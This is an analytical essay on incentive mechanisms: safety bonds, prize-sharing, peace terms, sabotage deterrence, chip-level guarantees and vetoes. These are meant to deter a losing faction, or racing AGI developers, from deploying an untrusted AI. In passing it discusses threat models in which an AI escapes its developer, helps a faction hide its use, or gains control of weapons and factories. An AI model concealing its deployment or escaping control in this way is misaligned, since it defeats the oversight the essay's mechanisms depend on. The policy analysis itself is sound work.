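Tan proposes to take the money before anything goes wrong. In Tan's race to deploy AGI, the leader would hand a large sum to an independent custodian, who would return it only once the system had proved safe. The follower posts nothing, so this cost does not cancel when a player compares leading with following. If the bond is K, a winner-takes-all race now reaches deployment when

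V > (I + (1 − π)K) / π

Tan finds that this matches the choice of a planner who counts both players if K is 2D, twice what each would lose in a catastrophe. With the same numbers as before (an investment of 1, a 90 per cent chance of safety and a loss of 100 for each player), the bond is 200. Deployment then starts when the prize reaches 23.3, the planner's threshold, instead of 1.1.

This formula takes the bond only if the system turns out to be misaligned. Since that happens 10 per cent of the time, the leader expects to lose 20. But Tan's text describes a different rule, under which anyone who deploys without an independent safety certificate loses the bond, whether or not harm follows. Tan has a good reason for this, because nobody could collect after human extinction. A leader without a certificate is then certain to lose K, and deploys when

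V > (I + K) / π

To match the planner, the bond now needs to be only 2(1 − π)D, which is 20. A bond of 200 would deter uncertified deployment until the prize reached 223, almost ten times the planner's threshold.

Tan concedes that nobody could post a bond of 2D, but replies that a smaller one would still help. The corrected figure makes this reply considerably stronger. Under the certificate rule, a bond of 20 is sufficient, whereas under Tan's formula it would raise the threshold only to 3.3. The gain shrinks if the planner also counts bystanders. If each player has 1 per cent of the world's population, the bond has to be 1,000, ten times what a player would lose if it were ruined.

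Tan also says that a large enough bond eliminates the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Such a bond does delay deployment until the planner would approve. But at a prize of 23.3, the leader still expects to lose 10 and deploys anyway because following would be just as bad.

A leader with a certificate keeps its bond, so the cancellation effect returns. If the certifier approved systems with a 10 per cent chance of causing ruin, the leader would again deploy at a prize of 1.1, no matter how large the bond. The certificate rule therefore works only if the certifier's standard is strict enough. Tan acknowledges that a leader may also rationally give up the bond to gain strategic dominance, and so combines the bond with a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser.

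Faction A would have to post its bond in peacetime, because a faction that is losing has little money to spare and no reason to limit its own options. A bond worth 0.3 to A would be $3 million per member at the American valuation of a life. At a hundredth of that valuation, it would be $30,000 per member, or $2.4 trillion in all. A government might be persuaded to leave some of its wealth with a foreign custodian, but probably not that much, and the government's enemies would have a reason to accuse it of a breach.

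### What the law charged by late 2026

By the end of 2026, companies faced some penalties, but these were far below the expected cost of a catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose AI models. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could pay up to $1.5 billion, less than 2 per cent of the $80 billion it would owe under Weil's method for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction.

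American law relied more on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Tam's *United States*, a summary of the new rules, reports that Illinois's law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits from 2028 and that New York's takes effect in January 2027. Tam contrasts these state laws with the federal government's preference for voluntary measures such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Audits and incident reports could give courts and insurers the evidence they need to price risk, but the laws themselves do not make companies pay more for having more dangerous systems.

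Congress was considering stronger measures. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced AI, covering users as well as makers. A faction that enlists an AI is a user, so such a law could in principle apply to its leaders.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. The Department of Commerce would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before blocking the model. This might restrain a company about to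 release a model, but it would not stop a foreign army from using one it already had.

These rules largely do not reach states at war. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *sovereign immunity* generally protects governments from lawsuits. Weil adds that even if governments waived this immunity, officials would respond more to political pressure than to damages, which normally come out of public funds. He therefore expects liability to work poorly if governments take over the most dangerous systems.

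Private insurers commonly exclude losses caused by war, so they have little reason to check a customer's precautions against the harm its AI might do in one. A rebel movement has no sovereign immunity, but it may keep its money and leaders where no court can reach them. A company competing for business is the easiest faction to make pay, and it usually has the weakest excuse for enlisting an AI it does not trust.

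### Threats from outside the war

Other governments can punish A without a court. They could impose sanctions, seize its assets abroad or join the war on B's side. They could also attack the AI.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence based on such attacks. They argue that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage should then discourage the attempt. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

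Unlike a fine, sabotage can prevent the catastrophe even if it does not deter A. If outsiders disable the AI 80 per cent of the time before it can do anything, a 5 per cent risk falls to 1 per cent. But an attack that only removes the AI leaves A as well off as if it had refused, so A's private threshold remains at one third however likely the sabotage is.

To deter A, outsiders must leave it worse off than if it had refused. Suppose that they discover the AI with probability s, disable it, and then make sure that B wins. A accepts only if

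0.5s + (1 − s)(0.1 + 0.9r) < 0.4

With a 50 per cent chance of discovery, A's limit is 22 per cent. At 70 per cent it is 7 per cent, and at 75 per cent A refuses any help. The 75 per cent threshold doesn't depend on how much A fears B, because a greater fear of defeat makes the threat worse and the AI's help more valuable in the same proportion. The threat is therefore better than a fixed penalty, which has to be larger for a more frightened faction. But it is weaker against a faction that is almost sure to lose without the AI. If A's chance of defeat without the AI were 95 per cent, outsiders would have to discover the AI 94 per cent of the time before A refused any help.

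Such high detection rates may be hard to achieve, because A may be able to use an existing AI without building a new data centre that other states would notice. A capable AI could also help A hide the arrangement. By the time an unusually successful offensive gave A away, the AI might already control weapons or factories.

A must also believe that outsiders would act. At a 5 per cent risk, the neutral states together have ample reason to intervene, but each would prefer another to do the fighting. If A had nuclear weapons, a neutral state might lose more by attacking it than the 0.05 it expects to lose from the AI. A threat to punish A after its victory is even less believable, because punishment would not undo the risk A had already taken, and A would by then have a powerful AI on its side.

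A threat also fails if A expects the same treatment when it refuses. Suppose outsiders are certain to impose a penalty as bad as defeat if A accepts, and have a 40 per cent chance of wrongly imposing it if A refuses. The difference is then 0.3, only just enough to deter A. Inspections can help A by letting it prove that it has not enlisted an AI.

The threat of sabotage might also make A act sooner. Suppose A's AI carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, which another month of testing would reduce to 2 per cent. A expects to lose 0.19 if it uses the AI now and 0.118 if it can wait safely. But if outsiders disable the AI during that month, A returns to an expected loss of 0.4. A therefore uses the AI immediately if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above about 26 per cent, and everyone faces five times the risk that would have remained after testing. Monitoring can have a similar effect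 on B. Tan warns that a laggard in the AGI race may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence if it sees that its rival is close to success.

Outsiders must announce their threat for it to deter A, but the announcement could also hurry A. They could reduce that risk by announcing the threat long before any war and making clear that it applies to using an untrusted AI, not to testing one. A would then have less reason to cut its tests short, though it would have to trust the outsiders to tell testing from use.

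## Making defeat less costly and giving outsiders a say

Fines, bonds and threats make the AI's help less attractive. Another approach is to improve A's outcome if it refuses that help. A expects to lose 0.4 by fighting on alone, and the size of that loss depends on what B would do after winning.

### Peace terms

Suppose B promises that if it wins, it will spare A's civilians and let them run their own affairs. If A believes this, its loss from defeat might be 0.1 instead of 0.5. Its private threshold then falls from 33 to 6 per cent.

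The terms also remove any social case for accepting, because B's defeat would still cost B 0.3, which is now more than A's defeat would cost A. If A refuses the AI's help, the two sides together expect to lose

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14

If A accepts and no catastrophe follows, they expect to lose

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26

Even perfectly safe help would therefore do more harm than good.

But A would still accept help from an AI with a 5 per cent risk. B can do better by offering the mild terms only if A fights without the AI. If A accepts the AI's help and loses anyway, defeat costs it 0.5 as before. Accepting then costs A at least 0.1, while refusing costs it only 0.08, so A refuses even safe help. This assumes that A is certain B will keep its word. With less trust, A's limits are as follows:

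| Chance that B keeps its promise | A's limit if the terms apply whatever A does | A's limit if they apply only when A refuses the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 19% | 16% |
| 75% | 13% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 6.1% | Refuses even safe help |

B gains from the conditional offer too. It expects to lose 0.278 if A accepts an AI with a 5 per cent risk, and 0.06 if A refuses. B comes out ahead as long as it would lose less than about 0.27 by keeping its promise after a victory, which is nearly as much as it would lose by losing the war. A victor usually loses far less than that by sparing a defeated population.

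B should not make all its terms conditional. It has no right to massacre people because their government enlisted an AI, perhaps without telling them. But it could reasonably withhold territory, self-government or an amnesty for A's leaders. The amnesty may matter most, because a leader who expects execution would accept a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, while one who could rely on a safe exile, and found it a tenth as bad as death, would accept at most 6 per cent. However, an amnesty would let someone who may have committed serious crimes escape punishment.

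Mild terms can also encourage people to start wars. With a 20 per cent chance of winning, a faction that would lose 0.5 in defeat gains from attacking only if victory is worth more than 2. If it would lose only 0.1, victory has to be worth more than 0.4. Terms that protect the population but let the attacker keep none of its conquests would reduce this temptation.

### Sharing the prize of an AI race

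In an AI race, the nearest equivalent to mild peace terms is prize-sharing, which guarantees the losing side part of what the winner gains. The best-known proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020), would have AI firms commit to donating a significant part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the trigger as annual profits above "a substantial fraction of the world's total economic output". Firms would sign before any had a serious prospect of such profits, when the pledge costs little. For a firm with a one-in-a-thousand chance of the windfall, promising half of it has an expected cost of one two-thousandth of the windfall.

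The clause was mainly a way to spread the benefits of AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that it could also make the race safer. They add it to the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which firms cut safety to get ahead and enmity, e, measures how bad a firm finds a rival's success compared with disaster. Each firm pledges a share τ of the prize to good causes. Let w be how bad the firms find those donations, again compared with disaster. The donations are the same whoever wins, so they drop out when a firm compares winning with losing. The firms then behave as if their enmity were only

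e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τw)

Take two firms that know each other's capabilities, with e at 0.5 and the highest possible capability, μ, also at 0.5. If they find the donations a fifth as bad as disaster, the formulas give these results:

| Share of the prize pledged | Probability of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 12% | 0.70 |
| All | 0% | 0.80 |

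The firms do best by pledging everything, because a prize is worth little to them if pursuing it will probably end in disaster. Even firms that found the donations 70 per cent as bad as disaster would prefer a full pledge to having no clause. The firms gain less from pledging in a safer race, such as one where capability matters four times as much (μ = 2). They then want a full pledge only if they find the donations at most about 40 per cent as bad as disaster.

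Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up profits while its rivals keep theirs. The clause can still help after one firm has pulled ahead. In the earlier example of this race, a leader ahead by 0.2 ran a 60 per cent risk of disaster to stay in front. If both firms pledged about 65 per cent of the prize, the leader could eliminate that risk and still win. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 0.87, and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.70.

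Tan instead gives part of the prize directly to the follower and works out how large that share must be. In Tan's race to deploy AGI, the leader deploys once the prize exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), where S is the follower's share. Setting this equal to the threshold of a planner who counts both players gives

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

With the numbers used before (an investment of 1, a 90 per cent chance of safety and a loss of 100 for each player), S* is 10/21, or about 48 per cent. Smaller shares do much less:

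| Follower's share | Prize at which the leader deploys |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 2.2 |
| 40% | 5.6 |
| 45% | 11.1 |
| 48% (S*) | 23.3 |
| 50% | Never |

At S*, both players have an expected payoff of exactly zero when the prize reaches 23.3, so neither deploys at an expected loss. A bond alone does not achieve this. Counting bystanders raises the share only slightly, to 49.95 per cent if each player has 1 per cent of the world's population, but the bond then has to be fifty times larger.

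Under an exactly equal split, each player would prefer the other to go first, even with a perfectly safe system, because the leader alone pays for the investment. Tan still thinks sharing too much is better than sharing too little, because people can recover from a delay but not from ruin.

Even an equal split does not restrain a player that trusts its own system more than its rival's. The player in the earlier example, which thought its own system 90 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 per cent, would still deploy whatever the size of the prize, even if it had to give up half.

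### Why a victor's promise may not bind

Bova and colleagues' model assumes that the winner honours its pledge, but once the race is over the winner has avoided disaster and would be better off keeping the money. Bova and colleagues show that firms would rarely want to leave the clause during the race, but this does not show that the winner would pay afterwards. They acknowledge that a firm with windfall profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

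Peace terms have the same weakness. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. It gives two main reasons why rational leaders may still fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the agreement.

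Suppose two states divide something worth 1 each year, and each values next year's share at nine tenths of this year's. A permanent claim to the whole is then worth 10. One state is growing weaker. It would win a war today half the time, but from next year only one time in five, and it would lose 1 by fighting, win or lose. If it fights now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer this year is everything, worth 1. From next year the rival can demand nine tenths, leaving the weaker state a tenth each year, just enough to make war unattractive. Those later shares are worth 0.9 today, so peace is worth at most 1.9, and the weakening state fights. A permanent equal split would give it 5, but nobody can make the rival keep to that once it is stronger.

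A concession can itself create the imbalance. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, and Fearon says one of their main reasons was that they did not trust him not to use the islands to press for more. Both sides had wanted to avoid the war that followed. A would be in a worse position than Finland, because by surrendering it would give up its means of resisting any later demand.

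AI could make the problem harder. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if only one country developed a superintelligence, it would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. By definition, other countries could not then hold it to its earlier promises. The post suggests two remedies, both undeveloped. Better lie detection could show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty, but it could not stop them from changing their minds. An AI that refused to help its own country disempower others would be a longer-lasting safeguard, if nobody could retrain it.

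A victor can also give away some of its power. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to transfer or limit the sources of its strength, to avoid being attacked before it has grown. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain something too. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could share narrow AI models that mainly help defenders with competitor states that credibly commit to stopping certain high-risk work. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly argues that China would be unlikely to lose its position if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's.

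Defences that A already has reduce the harm it would suffer in defeat, even if B breaks its word. But B will hesitate to arm an enemy it is still fighting, and A might use those defences to prolong the war. Neutral troops in A's cities might be easier for B to accept, if some country is willing to send them.

### Guarantees built into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a proposed technology that could make promises about AI easier to trust. Each advanced AI chip would have a separate security processor inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could prove to other states what the chip had been doing, or block computations that broke agreed rules. Two hostile blocs could each build a security processor for the same chip, which would lock if the two processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc would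 have to trust the other's design.

The chips could support two kinds of promise. A *balance-of-power guarantee* would stop one state from getting too far ahead, for instance by capping the computing power used in training or giving other states access to the leading models. A *sovereignty guarantee* would let a state pull ahead as long as it did not threaten others, such as by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer sovereignty guarantees. They expect lagging states to prefer balance-of-power guarantees, because a lagging state that waited might have little leverage left when an unforeseen weapon appeared.

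If states only verify each other's conduct, any of them can stop cooperating at any time. Rules built into the chips are harder to abandon, since changing them would require cryptographic signatures from all or most of the participating states. But if one state secretly got around the rules, the others would still be bound by them. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think verification may often be more stable.

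They also calculate that if winning an uncontrolled race is worth one and a half times as much as keeping the present balance, and the first to cheat would win 75 per cent of the time, a perceived 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep two states in such an agreement. This assumes that staying in preserves the balance of power. Faction A is already losing a war, so staying in probably means defeat, and a 10 per cent risk would not keep it in without better peace terms.

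Small violations would be hard to catch. If inspectors closely examined one finished device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 tampered devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 100. Training a powerful model in secret would take many chips, but running an existing one might take few. It is also unclear how to stop an army from replacing the restricted chips in its weapons once war begins.

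The technology could reassure A about B's AI but not about B's soldiers. It would be more useful if AI systems did more of B's fighting, because rules in their chips would then cover more of what B could do to A's people.

### Paying A to refuse

People who have no control over B can still offer A money or protection. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when bargaining costs nothing and everyone's rights are clear, people can resolve external costs by paying each other. If A has a right to use the AI, the people endangered by that use can pay A to give up the right.

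At a 5 per cent risk, A gains 0.255 by accepting, so a payment worth slightly more than that would persuade it to refuse. Each of the 98 neutral communities of A's size expects to lose 0.05 from the AI. If they all shared the cost, each would pay about 0.0026, a nineteenth of its expected loss. No neutral would pay the full 0.255 alone, but any six would gain by paying it together. Each neutral would gain more, however, by being among the 92 that paid nothing.

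A is harder to buy off when the risk is lower. At a 1 per cent risk, A's price rises to 0.291 and each neutral's expected loss falls to 0.01, so thirty neutrals have to contribute. At 0.3 per cent, the price slightly exceeds the combined expected loss of all 98.

A conditional pledge like the one in Bova and colleagues' clause could help here too. Six governments could sign a pledge that binds none of them unless all six pay. Each would then know that withholding its share would leave it exposed to the AI, which is worse for it than paying. The six still have to be chosen, and every government would prefer a different six. B could also contribute. It gains 0.218 if A refuses, so B and a single neutral could cover the payment together, and B can pay its part by offering milder terms.

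Outsiders who pay A not to enlist the AI also need A to keep its promise. If they pay everything upfront, A can still enlist the AI afterwards. They could instead pay in instalments for as long as inspectors find no sign of the AI, but then A has to trust them to keep paying after the danger has passed.

The larger difficulty is extortion. If A accepts at a 5 per cent risk, the outsiders, including B, together lose about 5.1, twenty times A's gain of 0.255, so A can demand far more than that gain in return for refusing. A can even threaten to accept at a 50 per cent risk, which it would never choose to do because its own expected loss would rise from 0.4 to 0.55. The outsiders would lose almost 50, so they might pay a great deal if they could not tell that A was bluffing.

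Paying one losing faction also shows others that finding a dangerous AI can benefit them. Suppose that outsiders pay A 0.26 to avoid a loss of 5.1, and that each imitator demands the same. The first payment would still be worthwhile with eighteen imitators. But if each imitator also had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe during the bargaining, four imitators would be enough to cancel the gain.

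Outsiders could weaken this incentive by making the same offer to every losing faction, whether or not it has an AI. A standing promise to protect any defeated population from massacre, for example, would give A most of what it needs without rewarding it for making threats. The promise might still encourage reckless wars, as mild peace terms can, and A could still ask for more. But A would have less to gain from carrying out its threat, and outsiders would have better reason to doubt the threat and refuse A's demands.

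### Letting others decide

All these offers leave the final decision with A. Other people could hold a vote or a veto, as Khrushchev did in 1962 when Castro asked him for a nuclear strike. Suppose A needs the consent of an ally that would lose 0.1 if A were defeated and 1, its whole population, in a catastrophe. The ally would accept a risk of at most 6 per cent. If it would lose only 0.02 from A's defeat, its limit would be 1.2 per cent. With a veto, the most cautious party sets the risk, whereas in Polborn's race the most reckless contender does.

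Neutral parties with no stake in the war would refuse any risk. B would refuse A even perfectly safe help, so a rule that gave B a veto would bar A from defending itself with AI. B would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger.

Legislators who cared only about A's people would accept the same 33 per cent risk as the faction as a whole, so requiring their approval helps mainly when leaders have more to fear from defeat than the public does. A leader might, for example, expect to be executed after a defeat that most people would survive. The legislature could restrain such a leader only if it knew the true risk, so it would need its own experts with access to the AI.

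A treaty could give bystanders a say before any war begins, provided that it binds the factions likely to need it. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, voting failed to protect the shared pool when it bound only some of the players. Aarne and Petrie suggest enforcing such a say with *operating licences*, without which advanced chips would stop working. Groups of states could then switch off much of each other's AI computing, and a lagging state could use this power to negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology. Giving B that power in wartime would also let it shut down A's ordinary computing. To prevent such abuse, the scheme could let a chip run with a licence from any one of several major states. A would then need only one ally among them, and that ally might want A to win whatever the consequences.

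None of these people has to represent those not yet born. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise public bodies and review their work but cannot block their decisions. A similar official in A might make the government explain why it was willing to risk ending humanity. A veto would do more, though it would add little if neutral states already had one, since they would refuse the risk anyway. The official's veto would matter most when living bystanders feared B enough to accept the risk. They might take a 5 per cent risk to avoid a generation of bad rule, while someone representing later generations would object that those generations had nothing to gain from it.

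### What can be arranged in a few days

If its front is collapsing, A may have only days to decide. B can announce peace terms within hours, but A may have no reason to believe them. B could quickly make them more credible by stopping its advance and letting neutral observers in. Stopping would also help because A finds the gamble on the AI more attractive as it loses ground during talks. If A's chance of defeat without the AI rose from 80 to 95 per cent over a week of negotiation, its private threshold would rise from 33 to 42 per cent.

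An ally can refuse consent in an evening, but its refusal stops A only if the ally already controls something A needs, such as the computers that run the AI. A small legislative committee could also meet in time if its experts had already examined the system. Six governments might agree on a payment within days, but they would be more likely to succeed if they had set aside the money and fixed their shares in advance.

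Prize-sharing, treaties and new chips take much longer. Bova and colleagues find that firms often have more reason to sign a windfall clause once they know who is ahead, but they warn against waiting, because persuading everyone and setting up the clause may take time. Acting before a war also helps because neither side yet knows whether it will need mercy.

Even a system that is already in place can be too slow. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a set of rules for the chips that might stay valid for three months before needing renewal. If A's operating licences also lasted 90 days and its front collapsed within ten, the chance of a licence expiring before the collapse would be only about 11 per cent. Daily licences would allow a faster response, but a communications failure could then shut down A's hospitals. Signatories also have to decide in advance whether silence counts as consent.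 If it does, A can send its request an hour before the offensive begins.
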